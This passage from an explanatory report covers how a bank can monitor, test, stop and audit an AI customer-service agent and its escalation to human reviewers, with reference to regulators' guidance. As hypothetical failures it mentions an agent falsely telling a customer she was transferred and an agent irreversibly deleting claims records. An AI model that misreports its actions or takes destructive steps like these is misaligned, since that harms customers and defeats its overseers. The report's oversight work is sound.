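| EU rules on distance selling | Possibly, if a refused dispute is a "justified case" |
| The CFPB's report | No |

The answer may change as the agent's job grows. According to an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calling a system "just a chatbot" doesn't settle its classification under the AI Act, which depends on what the system is for and how a firm uses it. If the bank let the same agent assess customers for an overdraft, the agent would be judging creditworthiness, which is on the Annex III list.

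None of the laws sets an amount above which a loss is significant. A $180 loss probably isn't significant for most cardholders, but it might be for someone who can't buy food until the money comes back. A bank that relies only on its $1,000 trigger could therefore miss people whom Article 22 protects, which is a legal reason to add a trigger for vulnerability.

If the cardholder paid by debit card, the US law that most directly governs the dispute is Regulation E, which doesn't mention a human. It requires the bank to investigate promptly and gives it ten business days, or longer if it credits her account in the meantime. An agent working alone could comply by investigating properly and on time. But the cardholder can report the error by phone and in her own words, so the bank can break the rule if its agent doesn't recognise that she is disputing a payment, as the CFPB warned in its report.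 A rule that gives her a review after a refusal wouldn't help then, because nobody has refused her claim.

The bank might find it simplest to offer a review to everyone whose claim it refuses. Suppose the agent refuses 500 disputes a day by itself and one customer in ten asks for a review. Those 50 reviews would keep slightly more than one reviewer busy. The workload is low because the other 450 customers don't ask, and some of them may not know they can. Colorado requires firms to explain the technology's role and the customer's rights within 30 days of an adverse outcome. This explanation is more likely to reach those customers than a general website notice, which is enough to satisfy the state's rule on advance warning.

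## How can a firm tell that its fallback works?

The law may entitle the cardholder to a reviewer, but that helps her only if one is available when the agent fails. To check this, the bank has to work out in advance how the agent could fail and then test what happens, because its written procedures can't establish it.

### Listing the failures

Failure-mode analysis is an old engineering method, and the US military set out a procedure for it in 1949. People who know the system list each way it can go wrong. For each one they write down the effect, how staff would notice, what takes over, who owns the problem, and when someone last tested the arrangement. Part of the invented bank's list might look like this:

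| Failure mode | Effect | How staff would notice | What takes over | Owner | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent confidently refuses a valid claim | The cardholder loses money and the bank may have broken the law | Rechecks of closed contacts, complaints | A reviewer reopens the dispute | Head of card disputes | November 2026 |
| The vendor changes the model without telling the bank | The escalation threshold no longer fits | Daily run of 500 old disputes with known answers | The previous version, or staff if the vendor has withdrawn it | Head of AI operations | Never |
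| The agent goes down completely | 10,000 contacts a day go unanswered | Automatic alarm | Staff for urgent cases, a web form for the rest | Head of customer service | March 2026, daytime only |
| The review queue floods | Customers wait and deadlines pass | Age of the oldest waiting case | Trained staff from other departments | Queue manager | June 2026 |
| The agent tells a customer it has transferred her, but it hasn't | She waits for someone who doesn't know about her | Nightly comparison of chats with the queue | Staff call her back | Head of AI operations | Never |

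For the two rows marked "Never" in the last column, the bank has a plan but no evidence that it works. It ran the outage test in the daytime, so the test doesn't show whether the fallback would work at 3 a.m., when two reviewers are on duty.

The problems in these rows also affect each other. If the agent goes down, its contacts overload the review queue, so the bank needs the same reviewers for both problems at once. A silent model change could also overload the queue by making the agent escalate more often.

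Engineers often rank the rows by scoring each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the scores. A full outage might get 8 × 3 × 1 = 24, because everyone notices it immediately. A silent model change might get 6 × 3 × 8 = 144. The ranking is useful here because a silent change could do more harm before anyone stops it, even though an outage looks worse. If the change raised missed escalations from 1% to 3% of closed contacts, the firm would miss 184 more a day. A daily check might limit the harm to a few hundred customers, while a monthly review could let it reach about 5,500.

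Multiplying the ratings can also hide how severe a failure is. A frequent minor failure (3 × 6 × 5) and a rare severe one (9 × 2 × 5) both score 90, so the bank should look at severe failures separately, whatever their total.

### What to measure

Six measures cover most of the path:

- The escalation rate is 8% at the bank.
- Needless escalations are easy for reviewers to record as they finish each case. Suppose they find 240 a day, or 30% of the 800.
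- Missed escalations number 92 a day in the running example, although the bank doesn't know that.
- Time to reach a person runs from the customer's first request, or from the moment a trigger should have fired, until someone who can decide the case picks it up.
- The override rate is the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers change or reject. The bank has to read it alongside the results from planted errors.
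- Repeat contacts are customers who come back about the same problem within, say, a week.

The rate of missed escalations depends heavily on the denominator. The 92 missed cases are only 1% of the 9,200 contacts that the agent closes. But if 560 of the 800 escalations were necessary, then 652 cases a day needed a person, and the agent missed 14% of them. The 1% is accurate, but a bank's board that sees only that figure won't know how often the agent misses cases that need a person.

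A bank can easily understate how long customers wait to reach a person. If it starts the clock when the AI agent hands over the case, it leaves out the ten minutes a customer may have already spent asking for help. If it counts only customers who got through, the average leaves out those who gave up. The bank should count the customers who gave up as a separate group, and report the wait that 95% of customers stay under as well as the average.

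The easiest way to look for missed escalations is to count repeat contacts, which the bank can do for all 9,200 closed contacts without rereading any. The count is only a rough guide, because some customers come back just to check on a refund, and others give up and never return. Repeats also distort the escalation rate. If a cardholder has to contact the bank four times before the agent passes her to a person, the log shows one escalation in four contacts. Counting by problem would show one problem that needed a person from the start.

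### When fewer escalations are bad news

Suppose the bank installs an update and the escalation rate drops from 8% to 6%. Managers will be pleased because the queue is shorter and customers wait less. The update may simply have enabled the agent to handle easy cases it used to escalate. But the rate could drop by the same amount if the agent were also mistaking a new scam for ordinary purchases 200 times a day.

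| Per day | Before the update | Better agent | Better agent that is blind to the scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Needless escalations | 240 | 40 | 40 |
| Necessary escalations | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Closed by the agent | 9,200 | 9,400 | 9,400 |
| Missed escalations | 92 | 92 | 292 |

The last two columns are identical in everything the bank can count in the review queue, including the improvement in the share of needless escalations. They differ only in the closed contacts, so someone has to read some of those.

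Rechecking 50 random closed contacts a day, as proposed earlier, would give the bank a sample of 300 in six days. It should expect about three missed escalations with the better agent and about nine with the blind one. If the bank investigates whenever a sample contains seven or more, it will catch the blind agent about four times in five. It will also raise a false alarm in about 3% of samples from the better agent, or roughly twice a year.

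The bank has to draw its sample from all contacts that staff didn't handle. Some systems log a chat as closed when the customer leaves in frustration, while others log it as abandoned. If the bank's system logs abandoned chats separately and the bank samples only closed ones, it will miss many of the customers it is looking for.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose instead that the reviewers recheck 300 closed contacts and find no missed escalations at all. It would be natural to conclude that there are hardly any. But if the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that the bank can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

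(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

That is about 91 of the 9,200 contacts the agent closes each day, so a sample with no failures is still just about compatible with the 92 missed escalations in the running example. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after no failures in n cases.

| Closed contacts rechecked, none missed | Highest rate still plausible | Missed escalations a day at that rate | Reviewer hours | Days at 50 a day |
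|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 535 | 7 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 91 | 40 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 28 | 133 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9 | 400 | 60 |

Being ten times as certain takes ten times as much work, and it also takes longer. A sample collected over 60 days may cover two versions of the agent, in which case it doesn't properly represent either.

If a firm finds three misses in a sample of 300, the estimated rate is 1%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 20 to 270 misses a day.

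All these figures assume that the reviewers recognise every missed escalation they see. If they recognise only half, they could find none in a sample of 300 even if the true miss rate were as high as about 2%, or more than 180 a day. The bank should plant some known misses in the sample to measure how many the reviewers catch.

A random sample also contains very few of the cases that matter most. If the agent refuses 500 disputes a day on its own, only about 16 of the 300 sampled contacts will be refusals. Even if all 16 are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 17%, or 85 wrong refusals a day. The bank needs a separate sample of refusals, and 300 with no errors would lower that limit to about 1%.

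Reviewers can find more missed escalations by using an AI judge to choose which contacts to read. If they took their 300 contacts from those that the 89% accurate judge flagged, they would find about 23 missed escalations instead of three. These examples can help improve the agent. The judge can't replace the random sample, though, because it may miss the same scam that the agent missed.

### Stopping the agent

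Once the bank has found a serious fault, it needs to stop the agent without making things worse. The kill switch should work outside the model, by withdrawing the agent's permission to credit accounts, refuse claims and send messages, because an instruction to stop would rely on the part that has gone wrong. The bank's software then has to complete or reverse any half-finished action and queue the open cases with their transcripts.

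The bank should also decide who may use the switch. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights argues that this authority has to exist before an incident, because a model can repeat the same fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices. The bank's agent closes about 380 contacts an hour on average. If staff spend two hours looking for an executive who can approve a shutdown, the agent will close nearly 770 more. A night supervisor should be able to stop the agent first and explain later, and the bank shouldn't punish someone who stops it for what turns out to be a false alarm.

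A complete shutdown would overwhelm the 20 reviewers by lunchtime, because they can finish at most 975 cases a day and would face 10,000 contacts. Switches that turn off only part of the agent's work can reduce this load. If the agent has started refusing valid claims, the bank can remove its power to refuse and let it keep looking up transactions and opening disputes. If the fault affects only subscriptions, the bank can send only those cases to staff. But the bank has to build these switches beforehand, and it may still need a complete shutdown for an unexplained fault.

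### Rolling back

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. It is usually better than running without the agent, provided the earlier version is still available. If a bank rents its model from a vendor, the vendor may have withdrawn the earlier version. The contract should let the bank stay on a fixed version for a stated period and require the vendor to give notice of any change.

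In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of US banking professionals, 35% said the hardest AI vendor risk to manage was ongoing monitoring and detecting drift, which is a gradual or unannounced change in how a model performs. This was the most common answer. The report recommends that contracts include audit rights and duties to monitor performance and give notice of drift.

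The bank can't rely on notice alone, so every morning it could run the agent on the same 500 old disputes and count how many answers have changed. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the bank first needs to know how many change on an ordinary day. If the usual number is five and one morning it is 40, the bank should call the vendor.

A rollback has to restore the model, instructions, tools and escalation threshold together, because a threshold that suits one model can be badly wrong for another, as Gupta found with IT tickets. A rollback also doesn't repair the decisions that the faulty version has already made. If the log records which version handled each contact, the bank can find the affected customers and reopen their cases instead of waiting for them to complain.

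The bank can first run the restarted agent in shadow mode. The agent proposes a decision on each case, staff decide without seeing the proposal, and the bank compares the two. The agent would be allowed to act again only after a few hundred cases, perhaps starting with credits, which are easier to undo than refusals.

### Working without the agent

If neither a partial stop nor a rollback is possible, staff have to run the service by hand. They can't do everything the agent did, so the bank needs to decide in advance which contacts to handle first. Suppose 600 of a normal day's 10,000 contacts are urgent, such as those about stolen or blocked cards or from customers who can't buy food. The 20 reviewers can handle those and 375 others. Everyone else gets a promise of a call back and a form that records the dispute and its date, because a legal deadline may already be running.

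If the agent is down for an hour with average volume, staff must handle the 380 contacts it would have closed. With their usual spare capacity of 175 cases a day, they will need more than two days to clear them.

A drill tests whether these calculations are right. The bank could start by diverting a random 2% of contacts to staff for a day. That is 200 contacts, about 184 of which the agent would have closed alone, so the drill slightly exceeds the team's spare capacity. Staff would handle all 200 from the beginning, without the agent's summary or suggestion. Later, the bank could switch the agent off completely for an hour, first on a quiet morning with extra people on duty and eventually at night with the normal team.

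In each drill, someone should record how long it took to stop the agent, whether it did anything after that, how long urgent customers waited, and whether any cases were lost between the two systems. The bank should also recheck a sample of the decisions that staff made by hand. If reviewers normally get 3% of disputes wrong but got 12% wrong during the drill, the service kept running but became less accurate.

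Drills tend to expose dependencies that nobody wrote down. For example, the reviewers' screen for merchant records might run through the agent's software and fail when the agent does. Drills can also expose outdated instructions, such as steps for manual work that describe a screen the bank replaced in 2024.

A drill is easier to handle than a real failure. Staff often know it is coming, an hour doesn't tire anyone out, and customers aren't all calling at once because they have read about the problem in the news. Drills also make some real customers wait longer, which is a good reason to rely mostly on small diversions rather than frequent full shutdowns. A full shutdown is still worth trying, because otherwise customers would be the first to find out if the plan doesn't work.

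### What resilience rules require

Financial firms in the EU already have to do much of this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and many others. It requires them to withstand, respond to and recover from disruption to their information and communication technology, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. DORA's text on Advisera's *Article 11* page requires firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year and after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions.

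Article 26 of the European Commission's more detailed rules (unrelated to Article 26 of the AI Act) specifies what a recovery plan must contain. The plan must state the conditions that activate it, assign clear roles and consider a list of scenarios, several of which match rows in the bank's table. The matching scenarios include the failure of a technology supplier and a shortage of the staff who keep operations going. Another is particularly useful for AI because it covers a critical or important function whose quality "deteriorates to an unacceptable level". An agent that answers every contact promptly but gets a tenth of them wrong would fit that description, even though it wouldn't set off an outage alarm.

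The rules on Advisera's *Article 25* page require tests to use severe but plausible scenarios and challenge the assumptions behind the plan. The tests must also check that staff and suppliers can respond adequately, and that critical or important functions can run for long enough on the backup arrangements. The firm must document the results and report any deficiencies to its management body. A bank with "Never" in the last column of its table would have trouble meeting these requirements.

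But DORA leaves a lot to the bank's judgment. The bank assesses whether card disputes are a critical or important function, and the rules don't say how many wrong refusals make quality unacceptable. An annual test is also infrequent for a system that its vendor might update every few weeks. Whether a new model counts as a substantive change will often be debatable, much as it is under the AI Act.

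Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported for Reuters on 13 October that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Three unnamed sources said supervisors feared that rapid advances in AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than expected. The article's examples are cyberattacks and rogue agents, and it doesn't mention customer service. The sources also said that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. A Chinese summary of the report, 中财网's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), adds that they asked whether banks could shut such systems down quickly, and that regulators want backups completely separate from the main systems.

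The ECB's public demands also concern attacks. In a letter of 7 July, it told the large banks it supervises to submit cyber resilience plans by 31 October. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) says the plans should cover regularly tested backup and recovery, with exercises for very fast attacks and for the loss of a cloud provider. A bank that prepares properly for losing its cloud provider will also be better prepared for losing its agent, but it could pass all these exercises without discovering that the agent wrongly refuses claims.

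*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies in cybersecurity and technology at 92% of lenders. Nearly three quarters received poor scores. These figures cover technology in general, so they don't show how many banks have a weak fallback for AI.

### Do 72% of banks lack a kill switch?

A more specific statistic has circulated since the summer. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) covered the Wolters Kluwer survey for the trade newspaper American Banker. The survey included no question about whether banks can stop a faulty model, though the headline implies that most can't.

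In April 2026, Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 US banking professionals at institutions ranging from community banks with under $1 billion in assets to those with more than $50 billion. About six in ten were directors, vice presidents or top executives. Wolters Kluwer asked them, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Of the four possible answers, 87 people (37.83%) chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 79 (34.35%) chose kill-switch protocols, together about 72%. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for adversarial attacks.

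Respondents had to name a weakest area, even if their bank was good at all four. The 72% would therefore include someone whose bank had an excellent kill switch but slightly better arrangements for everything else, and someone whose bank had a kill switch but struggled with regulatory reports. Random answers would still have given these two areas about half the votes. The survey also counted people, not banks, and more than one respondent may work at the same institution.

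The newspaper's error began in a press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026), which says that 34.35% of respondents reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". That is a much stronger claim than the survey supports. The company sells compliance software and services to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared. That doesn't make the answers false, and the article in Corporate Compliance Insights reports them correctly, as showing the two areas where respondents felt least prepared.

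In another survey, of 950 business executives by the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton (2026), bankers were more likely than executives in any other industry to say their AI controls were untested. Grant Thornton sells advice on the subject, and bankers may just be more candid than others or have a stricter idea of what counts as a test. To find out how many banks could stop an agent and carry on without it, someone would have to ask each one for the date and results of its last drill.

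## What do examiners and auditors ask to see?

An examiner can ask to read the report on a bank's last drill, while a survey company can only ask bankers how well prepared they feel. Much of US supervisors' guidance on what else to ask for dates from 2026, and very little of it is binding.

### The gap in the federal guidance

From 2011 until April 2026, federal examiners judged banks' models with the help of SR 11-7, guidance on how banks should develop, validate and govern them. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC then replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), both are too new and are changing too quickly.

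The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. If the invented bank uses a separate statistical model to estimate how likely its agent is to be right, that model probably counts. The agent itself doesn't count. The rule that sends every dispute above $1,000 to staff doesn't either, because the agencies also exclude simple deterministic rules. An examiner could therefore use the guidance to question how the bank calculates its confidence scores, but not how the agent decides what to tell a customer.

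The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank just for not following it. But CIMCON, a software vendor, points out that the agencies can still act on unsafe practices and violations of law. A bank whose AI agent wrongly refuses claims therefore can't defend itself by saying that SR 26-2 doesn't cover agents. CIMCON adds that there is no official checklist and that banks are expected to build their own.

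The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports dropping a framework that fitted language models badly, but warns that putting nothing in its place is risky. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, which is a reason not to rely too much on the word "guidance".

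The OCC added in April that the three agencies would soon publish a request for information about AI in banking, including the generative and agentic systems they had left out. Agencies use these requests to collect comments before deciding whether to write rules, so the requests don't impose new duties on banks.

### What examiners ask in practice

Examiners are already asking banks about AI without waiting for rules. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 Reuters report carried by the Daily Record, is based on three unnamed people familiar with the examinations. They said the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending and sanctions screening. Examiners also ask about human oversight, kill switches, vendors and their subcontractors, and contingency plans for failures. One of the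 three said examiners ask whether a bank could leave a vendor after a safety breach.

For now, the agencies are collecting information and not telling banks what to do. All three sources said examiners want to know who has the authority to intervene, which is less strict than requiring a named person. The hypothetical bank could answer that its night supervisor is allowed to stop the agent. That answer would be much weaker if nobody was working in that role at 3 a.m., so an examiner might well ask for the rota too.

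Later accounts go further than the Reuters report. One Reuters source said that AI comes up in every bank examination. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, turned this into a headline about "every routine bank examination". CIMCON adds the FDIC to the agencies that ask these questions, although Reuters' sources described only the OCC and the Federal Reserve.

Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told Crosman that a bank asked about its kill switch should be able to produce a rehearsed plan for who may use the switch, what triggers it, what the fallback is, and who tells the regulator and the customers. He doesn't count a switch as a control until the bank has tested it in production, so a successful test on a copy of the agent with no real customers wouldn't be enough.

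### The OCC's framework for its examiners

On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for examining banks' use of what the agency now calls super intelligence (SI), including the systems that the agencies had left out in April. The term comes from a recent executive order and covers everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, however capable the system is.

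In the framework, the OCC (2026) ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm that failure or misuse could cause. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The invented bank's agent can credit accounts and refuse claims, so an examiner would probably put it in a higher risk tier than a much more capable research assistant.

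The OCC groups its sixteen topics into six "pillars." The last column below gives examples of what the invented bank could show for each.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | What the bank could show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | Its list of permissions |
| Risk | What happens if the agent gets something wrong | An estimate of the harm from a wrong refusal |
| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions | The threshold, the triggers and tests of both |
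| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | The duties of the head of card disputes |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep serving customers | Reports on its drills |
| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Results from planted errors and internal audits |

According to Morrison Foerster's law firm summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC describes a human on the loop as having both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. A supervisor who is allowed to stop the agent but sees its refusals only in a monthly report lacks that ability.

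For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it detects, contains and suspends a faulty system, and how it keeps the service going, escalates problems and compensates for harm. This can include the fallback process itself and outside agents that contact the bank, such as a customer's AI assistant disputing a payment. On monitoring, the OCC mentions both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, so reporting only that an agent is right 98% of the time would be incomplete.

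The OCC uses "may" and "could" almost everywhere in its framework. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework or treat it as a set of new requirements. But Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such documents even though they aren't legally binding, so the framework may still work much like a set of requirements in practice.

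The OCC also used AI to help with the framework and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, but an auditor would want to know what the human changed.

### How hard examiners will press

Federal regulators have also made it harder for examiners to criticise a bank for poor records. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that standards from August direct examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than problems with process and documentation. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight for lower-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell (2026) in *Bowman*.

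The August standards could matter a lot for escalation, because failures there can do customers serious harm while costing the bank very little. Suppose the invented bank's agent refuses 500 disputes a day on its own and gets 2% of them wrong, at $180 each. Over a year it wrongly refuses 3,650 claims, worth about $657,000 in total. That wouldn't threaten a large bank, so an examiner who looks only for material financial risk may find little to criticize. Consumer law still applies to each refusal, so criticism would more likely come from a compliance examination.

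Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap the new limits on bank examiners, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

### State banks and the Treasury's framework

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of which also answer to a federal agency. The very largest banks mostly have national charters and answer to the OCC instead. In September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for the state agencies, published a guide to examining AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats the guide as a sign that states are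 starting to define AI oversight without waiting for a comprehensive federal rule.

State examiners may also draw on the Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The Treasury released it in February as one of six planned AI resources for the industry, according to Kuehner-Hebert's *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (2026). More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects state regulators to look to the framework for emerging best practice even if federal oversight becomes less aggressive (*Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

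The framework has 230 control objectives. If collecting evidence for each took two hours, one employee at a small bank would need more than eleven weeks. The bank could reasonably start with the objectives for systems that can refuse a customer something.

### The insurers' questionnaire

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators coordinate, has drafted a set of questions for companies about their use of AI, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, to add to its examination handbooks. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, joined a pilot that began in March. Some used the supplement in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to companies as a separate questionnaire.

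The NAIC (2026) published the fifth version of the supplement in its August meeting papers, with a timetable for a possible vote on a final version at its fall meeting. The supplement is optional for regulators, who can change or add questions. It states that its questions about an insurer's AI programme create no new requirements for that programme, but it starts from the position that insurers must demonstrate that their oversight works.

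Several questions bear directly on escalation and fallback:

- For AI that directly affects consumers, is there a human in the loop, and does the system handle a high volume of transactions?
- How does the insurer find and resolve exceptions and errors?
- Did it reduce staff when it introduced the system?
- How does it assess the system's autonomy and whether its actions are reversible?
- Does it identify, track and deal with complaints that result from AI?
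- When did it last test each high-risk model?

The staffing question is unusually good because the answer is a number that a regulator can check against the payroll. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia would have had to mention its 45 planned job cuts in its answer, and a regulator could then have asked for the call volumes. Asking whether a human is in the loop is much weaker, because an insurer can answer yes without revealing how long that person spends on a case.

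Insurers also have to classify each high-risk model. A model "automates" if no human intervenes, "augments" if it suggests an answer to a person, and "supports" if it gives information without suggesting a decision. UnitedHealth's account of nH Predict sounds like support, while the plaintiffs allege something closer to automation. A regulator who received only the company's classification couldn't tell which account was right, and would have to ask how often physicians departed from the prediction.

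The draft's standard questions don't cover that figure, how long a customer waits for a person, what takes over if the system fails, or whether anyone has tested the kill switch. A state that wants this information has to add its own questions.

### What a rating agency would accept as evidence

In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, gave a presentation to the working group behind the supplement. It is one of the clearest public accounts of the difference between having a policy and being able to show that it works, though Imsirovic said the presentation didn't change AM Best's rating criteria or create a formal assessment of AI governance.

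Imsirovic said an insurer should be able to demonstrate human oversight with a case in which a person challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process. As evidence of monitoring, he would look for an action the insurer took in response, such as moving a threshold or adding human review. He called a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change. For AI agents, he wanted more concrete proof, including tests of the agent's permissions, a log from which the company can reconstruct what happened, a kill switch that returns the process to a safe state, and a person with the authority to override.

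Asking for an example of an override is a good way to expose a reviewer who exists only on paper, but a busy firm can easily produce one. The invented bank's reviewers decide 292,000 cases a year. If they overrode the agent just once in 10,000 cases, the bank would still have 29 examples to choose from. An auditor should therefore pick the cases, rather than let the firm do so, and should also ask what share of planted errors the reviewers catch.

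The answer Imsirovic hears most often to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, asked whether firms were writing down their procedures. Imsirovic replied that most of what he learns comes from conversation and that he hasn't seen much documentation. AM Best has no official process for collecting it, so some firms may have documents he never asked for.

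Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared the failure of an AI agent to the sudden loss of a key employee, and would include the kill switch in ordinary disaster planning. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, contrasted a chatbot misinforming a customer, which an employee can correct, with an agent irreversibly deleting the company's claims records to free up storage. A reviewer cannot undo the deletion, however quickly the case reaches them, so an auditor should test the permissions of an agent with that kind of access before looking at the review queue.

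### Standards outside finance

A firm can also invite an outside body to check how it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, including internal audits and corrective action. Its controls include event logs. A certificate shows that the bank has a process for finding and correcting failures, but not that its reviewers catch 80% of wrong refusals or could cope without the agent for an hour.

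In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. Among other things, they recommend that hospitals monitor the quality of AI tools after installing them, train the staff who use them, and report safety events confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them. A hospital auditor could use one of those reports to trace an error back and check whether a clinician had a chance to stop it.

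### Following one refusal through the records

A similar exercise can use the cardholder at the invented bank. Suppose the agent escalated her $180 dispute on 4 December, but its summary left out her statement that she had cancelled her gym membership, and a reviewer approved the refusal. In February, an internal auditor decides to test for summaries that omit facts in the customer's favour, and follows her case from start to finish.

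| Step | What the bank's policy requires | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | A case below 95% confidence goes to a reviewer | The agent estimated 80% and escalated |
| Handoff | The summary includes facts in the customer's favour | The transcript mentions the cancellation, but the summary doesn't |
| Decision | The reviewer opens the transcript before refusing a claim | The reviewer refused after 70 seconds without opening it and gave "agreed" as the reason |
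| Repayment | The bank repays within two working days of learning of a mistake | She complained on 9 December, and the bank credited $180 the next day |
| Correction of the cause | Staff tell the agent's owner and search for similar cases | The complaints handler recorded the credit as goodwill and told nobody |

The escalation and the repayment worked. But because of the word "goodwill", the card-disputes department still counts this case as a correct refusal followed by a generous gesture, so nothing stops the agent from making the same omission with the next customer.

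Auditors check whether a control would work if everyone followed it, which they call its design, and whether people do follow it, which they call operating effectiveness. The bank fails on both because the policy requires reviewers to read the transcript, but the software lets them refuse a claim without opening it.

A single case can't show how common the problem is, so the auditor randomly samples 60 of the 1,200 refusals of subscription claims that reviewers approved in the previous three months. The auditor then compares each transcript with its summary. In nine cases (15%) the summary left out a cancellation, and in 24 the reviewer never opened the transcript. The best estimate is that 180 of the 1,200 summaries left out a cancellation, but the true number could reasonably be anywhere from about 85 to 320. Some of those customers may have been wrong about cancelling, so the bank has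 to reopen the cases to find out who is owed money.

That sample comes from the log, so it can't include a customer who is missing from the log. The auditor therefore also takes 30 complaints and looks for each one in the log. The auditor can also compare totals. If the bank's chat supplier billed it for 300,000 contacts in November and the log contains 298,500, someone has to explain the other 1,500. They could be duplicates or chats that crashed just before a handoff.

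Internal auditors usually write up a finding in four parts:

- Criteria: the policy requires reviewers to open the transcript before refusing a claim.
- Condition: they didn't in 24 of 60 sampled refusals.
- Cause: the software doesn't enforce the rule, and the daily target is 55 cases, which a careful reviewer can't reach.
- Effect: about 180 customers may have lost refunds in three months.

The cause that the auditor reports determines what the bank fixes. If the auditor had stopped at the log, he or she would have blamed the reviewer who spent 70 seconds on the case, and the bank would have retrained one person. Because the report also covers the target and the software, the bank can lower the target and block refusals until the reviewer has opened the transcript. Reviewers could still open the transcript without reading it, so before closing the finding, the auditor should plant some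 refusals with missing facts and count how many the reviewers catch.

### The records that the test needs

The auditor could only do this because the bank had kept a lot of records and could connect them to the same case:

- the policy in force that day, who approved it, and the agent's live settings
- a history of changes to the model, its instructions, tools, permissions and threshold
- the full transcript, the agent's original summary, its confidence, and each action with its time
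- what the reviewer saw and opened, how long the review took, the decision and the reason
- the reviewer's training, authority and targets
- complaints and repayments, linked to the original dispute
- results of rechecks, planted errors and drills, with what the bank changed afterwards

Imsirovic gave the working group a reason for banks to record more than the model's version number in the history of changes. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models did 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when they could use ten times as much computing, with no retraining. Approving a model therefore isn't the same as approving everything around it, and an auditor would need to know when the bank gave the same agent more tools or more attempts at each task.

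Missing records limit what an auditor can conclude. If the vendor has deleted the agent's original draft, an auditor who arrives in February can't tell whether the agent left the cancellation out of its summary in December or an employee removed it later. The contract has to require the vendor to keep original drafts for the audit, because nobody can restore them once they're deleted.

### Common findings

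US examination reports are confidential, so the public can't count examiners' findings, but people who work with regulated firms report some patterns. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026), which concerns financial advisers, reports that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI. Imsirovic describes firms that add a tool to an old process without changing who is responsible. The pilot works, more people use the tool, and the firm realises only later that it didn't adapt the process to the tool.

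These accounts and the earlier cases suggest what an auditor of an escalation path is most likely to find:

- The written threshold and the live one differ, often because someone changed the setting after an upgrade.
- The firm says a human reviews each case but can't show what any reviewer changed.
- The vendor updated the model and nobody repeated the tests.
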